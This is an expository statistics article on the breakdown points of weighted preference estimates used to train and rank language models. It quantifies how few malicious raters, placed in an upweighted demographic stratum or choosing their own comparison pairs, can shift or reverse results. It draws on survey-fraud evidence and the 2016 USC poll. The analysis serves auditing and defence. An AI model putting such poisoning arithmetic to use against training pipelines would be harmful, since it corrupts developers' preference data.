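# How few malicious raters can break a weighted preference estimate: breakdown points when an upweighted group is targeted

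## Raters, weights and the meaning of breakdown

Developers of language models ask people, called raters, which of two answers they prefer, and use the replies to train and rank the models. Raters rarely resemble the public that uses the models. Developers can correct for this by weighting the raters, so that a group with few members in the pool still counts for its full share of the population. Each rater in that group, including any malicious one, then moves the result further than a rater elsewhere, which changes the pool's exposure to sabotage. Statisticians measure this exposure with the breakdown point, roughly the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to make an estimate worthless. The usual definition treats all data points alike, so it needs some adapting for a pool in which some raters count more than others.

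### From comparisons to scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Collecting these picks is slow, and no developer can pay people to read everything a model produces in training. So developers fit a reward model to the picks they have. This is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reward model then automates the human judgement and scores many more answers than the raters saw. Training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, so an accidental or planted error in the reward model can spread to the language model.

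The standard way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952; Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its later theory and uses. Every option has a score $s$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

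The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and malicious raters can do harm only by changing those differences. Analysts fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero.

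An analyst fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed picks most probable. On a leaderboard, each language model gets one score. A reward model computes the score from the prompt and the answer, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. In both cases, each option gets only one score. If older raters prefer A and younger raters prefer B, the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how much each group counts.

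### How much one rater weighs

Such disagreements are large enough to matter. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 raters compare 28 language models. The raters were recruited across 22 strata, which are groups defined by recorded attributes such as age or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among American raters under 35 and fifth among those over 54. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups. A pool with too many young raters would therefore have ranked this model too high.

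Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) point out in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that raters for preference training are typically a convenience sample. Such a sample over-represents people who are easy to recruit. Post-stratification corrects for this after the data are collected. The analyst takes each stratum's share of the population from a census and gives the stratum that share of the total weight, regardless of how many of its members took part.

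The weight of one rater follows from two requirements. Let stratum $g$ make up a share $P_g$ of the population and have $n_g$ raters in the pool. The weights in the stratum must add up to $P_g$, and raters in the same stratum must count equally. Hence

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{n_g}$$

The weights sum to 1 across all strata, so a rater's weight is that rater's share of the total. If a rater supplies many comparisons, the analyst can split the weight evenly among them, as Sana and colleagues do in their proposed system. Otherwise, a rater could gain weight by labelling more.

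All the calculations that follow use the same hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters. Twenty of them belong to a stratum that makes up 10% of the population, so each has a weight of 0.10/20 = 0.005. The other 980 represent the remaining 90%, so each has a weight of 0.90/980, or about 0.00092. Without weighting, every rater would have a weight of 0.001. The small stratum is called the targeted stratum because the malicious raters will be in it. The weight ratio is the weight of a rater inside the targeted stratum divided by the weight of a rater outside it, here about 5.4.

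Some designers go further and give each of the two groups half the total weight, whatever its share of the population. Each of the 20 raters in the targeted stratum then has a weight of 0.5/20 = 0.025, and each of the 980 raters outside it has a weight of 0.5/980, or about 0.00051. The weight ratio rises to 49.

With two groups, the ratio has a compact form. Write $P$ for the weight assigned to the targeted stratum and $q$ for its share of the raters:

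$$\text{weight ratio} = \frac{P/(1-P)}{q/(1-q)}$$

The numerator is the group's target odds, and the denominator is its odds in the recruited sample. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Ten thousand raters with 200 in the targeted stratum would also give 5.4, though an adversary would need to place ten times as many people to control the same share of the weight. A stratum is upweighted, and so poses this danger, only when recruitment falls short of its target share. Recruitment can also push the ratio below 1. Petrova and colleagues aimed for strata of similar size and ended with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each. For a small minority that is more than its proportional share, so census weights should reduce the weight of each of its raters. (They apply the census shares to the fitted adjustments for each group, rather than to individual raters, but the direction is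 the same.)

### Breakdown, for a mean and for a median

The breakdown point has a history of more than half a century. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the notion to Hodges in 1967 and its general form to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971. The version that suits a finite pool comes from Donoho and Huber in 1983, and Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, set it out formally. Take a data set $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ values and an estimator $T$, the rule that turns the data into an estimate. Let an adversary replace up to $k$ of the values with anything at all, which yields a new data set $\mathbf{y}$. The finite-sample replacement breakdown point is

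$$\varepsilon^*(T, \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{\mathbf{y}} \big|T(\mathbf{y}) - T(\mathbf{x})\big| = \infty\Big\}$$

In words: find the smallest number of replacements with which the adversary can drive the estimate as far away as he likes, and divide by $n$. (There is a sibling definition in which the adversary adds values and leaves the old ones alone. It changes the figures slightly, from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$ for the mean.)

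Suppose five raters score an answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, for a mean of 4.4. If the last rater reports 1,006 instead of 6, the mean becomes 204.4. The mean shifts by one fifth of any change in a single score, so one rater can move it arbitrarily far, whatever the other four report. Its breakdown point is therefore 1/5, or $1/n$ for $n$ raters.

The median of the same scores is 4. It depends on the order of the values, so an enormous value counts only as one more value above the middle. The most damage an adversary can do with two raters is to replace the 3 and one of the 4s with enormous numbers. The sorted list then begins 4, 5, 6, and the median rises to 6, which is still a score that an honest rater gave. With three raters, the adversary controls the middle value and can set the median to any number. In general, moving the median arbitrarily far takes $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor$ replacements,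 where the brackets mean rounding down. In an unweighted pool of 1,000 raters, that is 500 replacements, compared with one for the mean.

Davies and Gather prove that no translation-equivariant estimator of a centre has a breakdown point above one half. Translation equivariance means that adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the estimate. Suppose half of the scores are raised by $\lambda$. The resulting list could be the original data with the raised half corrupted, or data in which every score was higher by $\lambda$, with the other half corrupted. An estimator that withstood the corruption of half its data would have to stay close to both the original estimate and that estimate plus $\lambda$, which is impossible once $\lambda$ is large.

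This definition fits preference data poorly because raters usually cannot report a value as extreme as 1,006. A seven-point scale ends at 7, and the share of raters who prefer A lies between 0 and 1. Davies and Gather observe that when the possible range of the answer is known, an estimator that never leaves that range has a breakdown point of 1. They find a similar problem in logistic regression, the family that includes the Bradley–Terry model. An estimator that always returns zero satisfies the natural symmetry condition and never breaks down. An auditor would also want to know how few raters can move an average from 4 to 5, which this kind of breakdown point does not measure.

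Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, deal with the problem by replacing infinity with a finite number. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest fraction of observations that an adversary must change to move the estimate by at least a chosen amount $\eta$. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, this becomes Donoho and Huber's definition. Multiplying the threshold breakdown point by $n$ gives the shift count, the smallest number of malicious raters who can move the estimate by at least $\eta$. Davies and Gather had pointed out two decades earlier that a finite threshold makes the definition lose its simplicity, because the answer then depends on the data and on the choice of $\eta$. For bounded preference scores, this tradeoff seems worthwhile. The classical breakdown point is still useful for distinguishing fragile types of estimator from robust ones.

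### The influence of a single rater

Breakdown concerns large corruption. For small corruption the tool is the influence function, which Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let $F$ be the distribution of the data, and let $\delta_x$ be a distribution with all its weight at the point $x$. Shift a sliver of weight $\epsilon$ from $F$ to $x$ and see how far the estimate moves per unit of weight:

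$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\epsilon}$$

The influence of a data point $x$ on the mean is $x$ minus the mean, which grows without limit as $x$ does. Its influence on the median depends on which side of the median $x$ falls and how tightly the data cluster there, but doesn't increase as $x$ moves further out. Statisticians call an estimator with bounded influence B-robust. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains that the bias of such an estimator under slight contamination also stays bounded, to a first approximation.

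Influence is a rate per unit of weight, so it also applies to raters with unequal weights. When a rater of weight $w$ switches from $x$ to $x'$, the estimate moves by roughly $w$ times the difference between the two influences. For a weighted mean, the movement is exactly $w(x' - x)$. In the standing example, a rater in the targeted stratum who raises a score from 4 to 7 moves the mean by 0.015, while the same change by a rater outside the stratum moves it by less than 0.003. Under equal voice, the targeted-stratum rater would move the mean by 0.075. Influence is a derivative and is reliable only near its starting point, so for estimators more complicated than the mean, adding up influences can mislead when there are many malicious raters.

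### Counting heads and counting weight

Donoho and Huber's definition divides the number of replaced values by $n$, so it counts every rater equally. In a weighted pool, breakdown can also be measured by weight. The head-count breakdown point is the smallest fraction of raters, chosen by the adversary, whose corruption can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. The weight breakdown point is the smallest combined weight of malicious raters that can do the same.

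If every rater has weight $1/n$, then any $k$ raters carry $k/n$ of the weight, and the two questions have the same answer. This holds only when all the weights are equal. The weights sum to 1, so if one rater carries more than $1/n$, another must carry less, and two groups with the same number of raters can then carry different amounts of weight.

Take an estimator that fails as soon as a tenth of the total weight is corrupt. The standing example gives these counts:

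| Weighting | Weight ratio | Fewest raters who carry a tenth of the weight | Fewest if all sit outside the targeted stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Population shares | 5.4 | 20 | 109 |
| Equal voice | 49 | 4 | 196 |

The weight breakdown point is 10% in every row, but the head-count breakdown point falls from 10% of the raters to 2% and then to 0.4%. The last column rises because the targeted stratum's extra weight comes from everyone else, so an adversary who can recruit only from the majority has a harder job under either weighting.

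Weights can also be represented as copies of raters. The ratio of 5.4 is exactly 49 to 9, so making 49 copies of each rater in the targeted stratum and 9 of each rater outside it gives an unweighted pool of 9,800, of which 980 copies, or 10%, come from the targeted stratum. A weighted mean over the original raters equals a plain mean over the copies. But corrupting one person in the targeted stratum corrupts all 49 of that person's copies, so an ordinary breakdown calculation on the enlarged pool, which assumes that each entry must be corrupted separately, overstates the number of people the adversary needs. *Weighted M-estimators for multivariate clustered data* (2014) works out the breakdown point of weighted M-estimators (estimators that minimise a sum of losses, as the mean and the median both do) by comparing them with their unweighted versions.

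Hampel would probably not have objected to a second definition. He never felt the need for a general explicit definition for finite samples, and wrote that "different needs require different definitions". For estimators that fail at a fixed share of the weight, an auditor can convert that share into a head count by sorting the raters from heaviest to lightest and adding up their weights until the total reaches it. The number of raters added, divided by the pool size, is the head-count breakdown point.

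## Deciding which corruption and which failure to count

The number of malicious raters needed to break a weighted estimate depends on how much weight they hold, what they control, whether they replace honest raters or add to them, and what the auditor counts as a failure. An auditor who counts raters from heaviest to lightest assumes the adversary can corrupt the heaviest first, and a less capable adversary would need more raters.

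### Scattered or placed

Suppose four of the 1,000 raters in the standing example are malicious. If every rater is equally likely to be one of them, the expected corrupted weight is four times the average weight. The weights sum to 1, so the average is 1/1,000 and the expected corrupted weight is 0.4% under any weighting. But if the adversary places all four in the targeted stratum, they carry 4 × 0.005, or 2%, of the total weight, and under equal voice they carry 10%.

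Placing the malicious raters in the targeted stratum therefore multiplies the corrupted weight by 5 under population shares and by 25 under equal voice. These multipliers are lower than the weight ratios of 5.4 and 49 because they compare a rater in the targeted stratum with the average rater, and the heavy raters raise that average.

Random corruption can also hit the targeted stratum by chance. The chance that at least one of four randomly chosen raters is in that stratum is about 8%, and the chance that all four are is about one in 8.5 million. An auditor who flips the labels of randomly chosen raters and checks the estimate will practically never see the worst case, and may conclude that the weights add almost no risk. Random flips are a poor model of sabotage, though they are a fair model of tiredness or misreading if these are equally common in every stratum.

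The adversary can guess which groups are upweighted without seeing the weights, because census shares are public and anyone who has run a survey knows roughly which groups are hard to recruit.

### Labels only, or pairs as well

In the simplest arrangement, the system assigns the pairs and a rater controls only which answer wins. Some platforms give raters more freedom, for instance by letting them skip a pair or write the prompt. A rater with enough freedom can use every comparison on the two options he cares about.

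Consider a leaderboard of 28 models, the number that Petrova and colleagues compared. It has 378 possible pairs. If the 1,000 raters of the standing example make ten comparisons each on randomly assigned pairs, each pair receives about 26 comparisons. Four malicious raters in the targeted stratum then hold 2% of the weight on an average pair. If they can choose their pairs, they can put all 40 of their comparisons on A against B. The honest raters spread their 98% of the weight over 378 pairs, which leaves about 0.26% on this one. The four now hold 88% of the weight on the pair. Even without demographic weights they would hold 60%, so pair selection can be a bigger problem than weighting. (A Bradley–Terry fit softens the blow somewhat, because comparisons of A and B with the other 26 models also inform their scores.)

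The theoretical literature makes the same distinction. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, study how to combine many people's rankings into one. They note that earlier work on the Bradley–Terry model limits the adversary pair by pair, which rules out this kind of concentration. They instead let the adversary corrupt any part of the data, up to a total budget. In their setting every person ranks every option, so an adversary with 2% of the people also has 2% of the votes on each pair. An auditor can't rely on that guarantee on a platform where raters pick their own comparisons.

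### Replacing honest raters or joining them

In Donoho and Huber's definition, the adversary replaces data points. In a rater pool, the adversary could do this by bribing a rater, taking over an account, or having recruited the rater before they joined. The adversary could also add new raters who falsely claim to belong to the targeted stratum. If the analyst then recomputes the weights, each rater in the stratum, including the new ones, gets less weight because the stratum's fixed share is split among more people.

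Let the stratum have $m$ honest raters and a share $P$ of the total weight. The corrupted weight of $k$ malicious raters is

$$\text{replacement: } P\,\frac{k}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{joining: } P\,\frac{k}{m+k}$$

With $P$ = 0.1 and $m$ = 20, four replacements hold 2% of the weight, and four joiners hold 0.1 × 4/24, or about 1.7%. A fifth joiner makes up the difference exactly. The gap widens with larger numbers, and it also matters whether the analyst recomputes the weights at all. Some pipelines might fix each group's weight per rater in advance, and then joiners enter at the full 0.005:

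| Malicious raters | Replacing members of the stratum | Joining, weights recomputed | Joining, weights fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | impossible | 8.3% | 33% |
| 1,000 | impossible | 9.8% | 83% |

With recomputed weights, joiners who all claim the same stratum can never carry more than its 10% share of the total weight. In an unweighted pool with 1,000 honest raters, 1,000 joiners would carry half of the weight. Post-stratification thus makes a few joiners more dangerous, but it makes a large group less dangerous if they all claim one stratum. Joiners who spread their false claims over every stratum can escape this limit by outnumbering the honest raters in each.

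Corrupted weight understates the advantage of replacing raters over adding them, because an adversary who replaces raters can choose whom to remove. Suppose the 20 members of the targeted stratum split evenly between A and B, and the adversary wants B to win. Adding four raters who vote for B cuts A's share of the stratum from 10 in 20 to 10 in 24, or 42%. Replacing four of A's supporters with raters who vote for B cuts it to 6 in 20, or 30%. The stratum counts for a tenth of the total, so A's overall share falls by 0.8 percentage points with the additions and by 2 points with the replacements.

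A malicious rater already in the pool can also change strata by giving a false answer to a demographic question, which leaves the pool the same size. Four raters from the majority carry 0.37% of the weight, but they carry 1.7% if they claim to belong to the targeted stratum.

Joining is the weaker attack per rater, but probably the easier one. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, then its head of survey methods, explains that people can easily adopt a fake identity in "opt-in" surveys, which anyone may sign up to take. In her hypothetical example, someone with five AI-run accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for a dollar apiece, would earn $30,000 a month. Nobody can volunteer for Pew's own panel, because Pew draws home addresses at random and invites people by post. NORC (2026), another American survey organisation, cites a 2023 study by Bell and Gift in which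 respondents deliberately evaded screening and submitted the same survey repeatedly under different identities. Each account enters the calculation as a separate rater, so a count of four malicious raters might mean four people or one person with four accounts.

Unless stated otherwise, the counts below are for malicious raters who replace honest raters in the targeted stratum and control only their own labels. If an adversary instead adds raters to a stratum of $m$ raters, matching the weight of $k$ replacements takes $km/(m-k)$ additions. With $m$ = 20, matching 10 replacements takes 20 additions, and no number of additions can match 20 replacements.

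### False membership in online surveys

Political pollsters have collected the best evidence on who claims to belong to small groups. People select themselves into these pollsters' opt-in surveys, as they do into the convenience samples that developers use for preference data.

The most recent large test is Mercer (2026), *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study of 11,114 respondents who said they were American adults. They took an opt-in survey without demographic quotas between 14 and 19 November 2024. Mercer compared three ways of finding "bogus" respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward.

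His trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done. Ten per cent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, 9% had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 6% used a social media platform that Pew had made up. A single "yes" was enough to flag a respondent. The second method was a commercial prescreening system, which checks for inattention, pasted or irrelevant text and signs of technical deception. Pew let people who failed it complete the survey anyway, to see what removing them would have changed. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked them up in a national file of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and 73% of those matched a record.

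The table gives the share of respondents each method flagged and how much more often it flagged people who said they were Hispanic than people who said they were non-Hispanic White. The last three columns show how many of the remaining respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which few truthful people would do.

| Method | Flagged | Hispanic minus White flag rate | 10+ "yes" answers, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Hispanic |
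|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | – | – | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Trap questions | 18% | +22 points | 1% | 2% at most | 2% at most |
| Prescreening | 48% | +19 points | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Voter file | 64% | +6 points | 12% | 25% | 18% |

Trap questions and prescreening were also especially likely to flag respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29. In a separate test, Pew randomised the order of the possible answers, which would have made almost no difference if respondents were attentive. Moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of 7 points among all adults, 11 among young adults and 12 among Hispanic respondents.

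Insincere respondents tend to say they are young or Hispanic, "likely falsely in many cases", so Mercer warns against concluding that people in these groups are careless. Recruiters are short of young and Hispanic respondents and seek them out, so a false claim helps a person qualify for paid surveys. Questionnaires also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question, so someone who says yes to everything is counted as Hispanic even if they aren't.

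Bogus respondents want money rather than a particular result, so they are at most a stand-in for malicious raters. But their errors don't cancel out. When Pew asked how people had voted in 2024, respondents with 10 or more "yes" answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study of the 2020 election, such respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points, depending on the sample. Mercer suspects that many simply name the winner. Among voters under 30, Trump led by 2 points before screening, and Harris led by 6 after prescreening.

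The screening results are less reassuring about sabotage, because a malicious rater who reads every question will avoid implausible answers, such as claiming to have been in space. Identity checks were counterproductive here because people who refused to give their details were more often genuine. Of those who refused, 3% gave 10 or more "yes" answers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, though possibly not their own.

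An older data set allows a rough estimate of how clustering affects the corrupted weight. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) drew on more than 60,000 interviews from three opt-in sources, a crowdsourcing platform, and two panels that recruit by random address. In the chapter *Cases tripping flags for bogus data disproportionately say they are Hispanic* (2020), Pew reports that 30% of the suspicious respondents said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents and 16% of the population. Weighting this sample to the census would multiply each self-described Hispanic respondent's weight by 1.6 and reduce everyone else's by about 7%. The suspicious respondents' share of the weight would then be 13% higher than their share of the sample, so if they made up 5% of respondents, they would carry about 5.7% of the weight.

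The increase is small because the weight ratio is only 1.7. The effect on the group's own estimate is much larger. Removing the bogus cases from the opt-in panels changed Trump's approval by an average of 1 point among White respondents and 5 points among Hispanic respondents. On the crowdsourcing platform, the Hispanic figure changed by 18 points. In the address-recruited panels, no subgroup's figure changed by more than 1 point.

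An error of this size reached the news in December 2023, when a fifth of the respondents under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Keeter and colleagues (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, used the same wording to ask a panel of 5,140 adults whom Pew had recruited by random address. Only 3% of young adults agreed, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. The problem doesn't seem to be fading. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, writes that fake respondents have become more sophisticated and harder to eliminate, and that they particularly affect estimates for Hispanic and young adults.

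### One heavy respondent in 2016

A heavily weighted respondent can move a poll without lying. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran a tracking poll that usually had Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton when other polls didn't. Nate Cohn of The New York Times traced part of the difference to a single panellist in *How One 19-Year-Old Illinois Man Is Distorting National Polling Averages*. The man sincerely supported Trump, and few other young Black men had joined the panel, so the pollsters gave him a very large weight. An excerpt in FlowingData's *how one man shifts national polls* (2016) puts his weight at up to 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest.

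The panel had around 3,000 members, so a respondent with thirty times the average weight carried about 1% of the total, twice the share of a rater in the targeted stratum in the standing example. Adding a respondent of that weight to Trump's side improves his margin by about 1 point, the effect Cohn reported. The man alone was enough to lift Trump's support among Black voters into double digits. The poll used only the last seven days of responses, and when the man's last response fell outside that window, Clinton took the lead for the first time in a month.

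The Los Angeles Times replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* that his effect on Trump's overall support was often less than a point. Another heavily weighted young Black man on the panel strongly supported Clinton and moved the result toward her when he took part. The pollsters had also weighted the sample to match the 2012 election result, using respondents' reports of how they had voted. When the newspaper removed this adjustment, the result generally shifted by 1 to 2 points, and the lead passed from Trump to Clinton in three of the poll's 14 weeks.

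Reported votes are a risky basis for weights because some people claim to have backed the winner when they didn't. The sample may then contain too few real Obama voters, even though the weighted total looks right. Lumley (2016), in *Weighting surveys*, makes the same objection, noting that analysts know how the population voted in 2012 but not how it would say it had voted. The people who misreport their votes end up in the wrong group, but they are ordinary respondents who aren't trying to distort the poll. Lumley thinks that Cohn's article exaggerated the man's effect on polling averages, but he agrees that the man's weight was large because the pollsters had defined their groups so narrowly that one unusual person could stand for a whole group. They then interviewed the same panel repeatedly, so the bad luck persisted.

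Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, defended the decision not to cap the weights. In comments that appear in Gelman (2016), *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, he said that removing the man would change the estimated popular vote by less than one percent, well within the poll's confidence interval. Gelman accepted that one respondent must have some influence, but thought a better estimation method would have given this one much less.

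### Choosing the failure

Kapteyn and Cohn were partly talking about different failures. A movement of less than a point was small compared with the poll's uncertainty but enough to change who was ahead. An auditor of a preference estimate also has to choose whether to define failure by the size of the shift relative to uncertainty or by a change in which option leads.

Classical breakdown doesn't help with either failure, because a weighted share of votes cannot go to infinity even if all 1,000 raters are malicious. Bradley–Terry scores can, but with two options the fitted gap becomes infinite only when one option wins every comparison. The adversary would have to replace every rater who had ever voted the other way, and a developer would want to know about the danger long before then.

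The shift count avoids the problem by asking only for a movement of at least $\eta$. The reversal count asks instead for a change of leader: it is the smallest number of malicious raters who can reverse which of two options ranks higher. Let $M$ be a set of malicious raters, $|M|$ their number, and $T_M$ the estimate after they have changed their labels. If A leads B in the honest data, the reversal count is

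$$K_{\text{rev}} = \min\big\{\,|M| : \min\,\big[T_M(A) - T_M(B)\big] < 0\,\big\}$$

The inner minimum runs over all the labels that the raters in $M$ could give.

According to Cohn, one man's presence or absence decided the leader in the week he dropped out, which makes the reversal count 1.

The reversal count suits a decision between two options, such as which of two models to release, but it depends heavily on how close the contest is. If A leads very narrowly, one rater can reverse the result under any weighting, and the auditor learns little about the weights from the low count. The shift count for a weighted share depends much less on the lead, so it is better for comparing weighting schemes. It requires the auditor to pick $\eta$, which has no natural value. One sensible choice is the smallest change that would alter what the developer does.

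A leaderboard with many options needs a measure of how far the whole ranking has moved. The usual one is the normalised Kendall tau distance, the fraction of pairs that two rankings put in a different order. Four options form six pairs. The rankings ABCD and BACD disagree on one of them, so their distance is 1/6, and the distance between ABCD and DCBA is 1. Goibert and colleagues use such distances to define a breakdown function. Let $p$ be the distribution of the raters' rankings, $T(p)$ the combined ranking and $d$ the distance. For a level $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

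$$\varepsilon^*(\delta) = \inf\Big\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\big(T(p),\,T(q)\big) \ge \delta\Big\}$$

The total variation distance TV is usually defined as the share of the distribution that has to move to turn $p$ into $q$, so the δ-breakdown point $\varepsilon^*(\delta)$ is the smallest corruption that can move the combined ranking by at least $\delta$. Since no two rankings can be more than 1 apart, setting $\delta$ to infinity would be meaningless, and Goibert and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve of $\varepsilon^*(\delta)$ rather than at a single value of $\delta$.

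Their examples show why. They study the Kemeny median, the ranking with the smallest average Kendall tau distance from the raters' own rankings. In one case with four options, corrupting less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs. When the raters are almost indifferent among all the options, a tiny corruption can reverse the whole median ranking. When nearly all of them agree on one ranking, the adversary must corrupt a large share of the distribution to change anything. The fourth example lies in between, with raters concentrated on two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options. A small corruption swaps those two, but larger changes require much more. Goibert and colleagues compare this to fake reviews, which can easily lift a product above its closest rivals.

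Kendall tau distance treats all pairs alike. On a leaderboard of 28 models, swapping the top two adds 1/378 to the distance, the same as swapping the bottom two. If a developer cares mainly about first place, the reversal count for the top two models is more informative than any value of $\delta$.

The definition also applies to weighted raters if $p$ gives each ranking the total weight of the raters who hold it. The δ-breakdown point is then an amount of corrupted weight, which the auditor can convert into a number of raters by counting from the heaviest down. The auditor can also use it to rule out attacks through a single group. The targeted stratum in the standing example carries 10% of the weight, so if $\varepsilon^*(\delta)$ exceeds 0.10, malicious raters confined to that stratum cannot move the ranking by $\delta$, even if they replace all 20 of its members.

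## Counting raters for a weighted mean or a weighted vote

Many failures depend only on how much weight the malicious raters carry between them, so the auditor can count raters from the heaviest down. With sorted weights $w_{(1)} \ge w_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge w_{(n)}$ and a failure that requires a corrupted weight of $c$, the count is

$$K(c) = \min\big\{k : w_{(1)} + w_{(2)} + \dots + w_{(k)} \ge c\big\}$$

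This heaviest-first rule gives the smallest possible count because no group of $k$ raters outweighs the $k$ heaviest. If the $k$ heaviest fall short of $c$, so does every other group of $k$.

The value of $c$ depends on the estimator and the failure. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) notes that a weighted median stays bounded as long as the corrupted values carry less than half of the total weight. In the standing example, the 20 raters in the targeted stratum carry a tenth of the weight, so an adversary who starts with them needs another 436 raters to reach half, or 456 in all. Starting with the lightest raters would take 545, and without weights the number would be 500. *A Note on Location Parameter Estimation using the Weighted Hodges-Lehmann Estimator* (2023) uses the same two orders, heaviest first and lightest first, to bracket the breakdown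 point of a related estimator, with the best case when the corruption falls on the smallest weights. The bracket can be very wide, as under equal voice, where the 20 heaviest raters carry half of the weight and the 980 lightest carry the other half.

### From a share of the weight to a number of people

Robustness results for weighted data usually measure corruption as a share of the total weight. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) studies machine learning spread over many computers, some of which may send false updates. It counts the dishonest computers' share of the weight, not their number. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) does the same for the generalised median, the object with the smallest total distance to all the others. If the values 1, 1 and 2 have weights 1, 1 and 3, this median is 2, because that value has three-fifths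 of the total weight.

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) takes the larger of the two shares, so four malicious raters in the targeted stratum count as 2%, their share by weight, and four outside it count as 0.4%, their share by number. In federated learning, a participant has a large weight because it holds a lot of data. Its updates should therefore be precise, so the method tolerates less deviation from it than from a small participant. This defence doesn't carry over to demographic weights. A rater in the targeted stratum has a large weight because few similar people joined the pool, so an unusual answer from this rater is no more suspicious than the same answer from anyone else.

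Ke and Avella Medina extend their threshold breakdown point to weighted data by measuring how much weight the adversary moves. They report the result in units of $1/n$ so that it is comparable with the unweighted version. In a pool of 1,000 raters, moving 2% of the weight therefore counts as 20 observations under any weighting, even though just four raters in the targeted stratum hold that much weight. To find the number of people, an auditor must apply the heaviest-first rule to the 2%.

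### Scores without a limit, and scores with one

A rater of weight $w$ must change a score by $\eta/w$ to move a weighted mean by $\eta$. To raise the mean by 1, a single rater in an unweighted pool must raise a score by 1,000 points. A rater in the targeted stratum must raise it by 200 points under population shares and by 40 points under equal voice.

If scores have no limit, one rater of any weight can break the weighted mean, so the head-count breakdown point is 1 in 1,000 under all three weightings. The weight breakdown point equals the weight of the lightest rater, so it falls from 0.1% to 0.092% and then to 0.051% as each majority rater's weight decreases. Neither figure measures the extra power of the targeted stratum.

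A bounded scale makes the count informative, but the count then depends on how far each rater's score can move. Suppose the adversary wants to raise the mean on a seven-point scale. A rater in the targeted stratum, with weight 0.005, who would honestly give a 6 can add 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 by giving a 7. A rater outside it, with weight 0.00092, who would honestly give a 1 can add 0.00092 × 6, or about 0.0055. The auditor should therefore sort raters by weight times the distance their score can move in the adversary's direction. When that distance is the same for everyone, this is the same as sorting by weight, heaviest first.

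### Shifting and reversing a vote

Votes are the simplest bounded scores. Let a vote for A count as 1 and a vote for B as 0, so that the weighted mean is A's share of the vote. A rater of weight $w$ who switches from A to B lowers that share by exactly $w$. If the adversary uses raters of equal weight, the shift count for a movement of $\eta$ is

$$K_{\text{shift}} = \left\lceil \frac{\eta}{w} \right\rceil$$

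where the brackets mean rounding up. A shift of 0.02, or two percentage points, takes 0.02/0.001 = 20 raters without weights and 0.02/0.005 = 4 under population shares. Under equal voice the quotient is 0.8, so one rater is enough. (The same shift in vote share changes a Bradley–Terry score by more when the vote is lopsided than when it is close.)

For a reversal, the margin is what matters. A switched vote takes $w$ from A and gives it to B, which moves the margin by $2w$. If A leads by a margin $M$, the adversary needs $2wk > M$, so

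$$K_{\text{rev}} = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{2w} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets now mean rounding down. The extra 1 is there because a tie is not a reversal. With a 52–48 result, $M$ is 0.04. In an unweighted pool, 20 switches produce a tie and the 21st puts B ahead. Under population shares, the fifth switch does so, and under equal voice the first.

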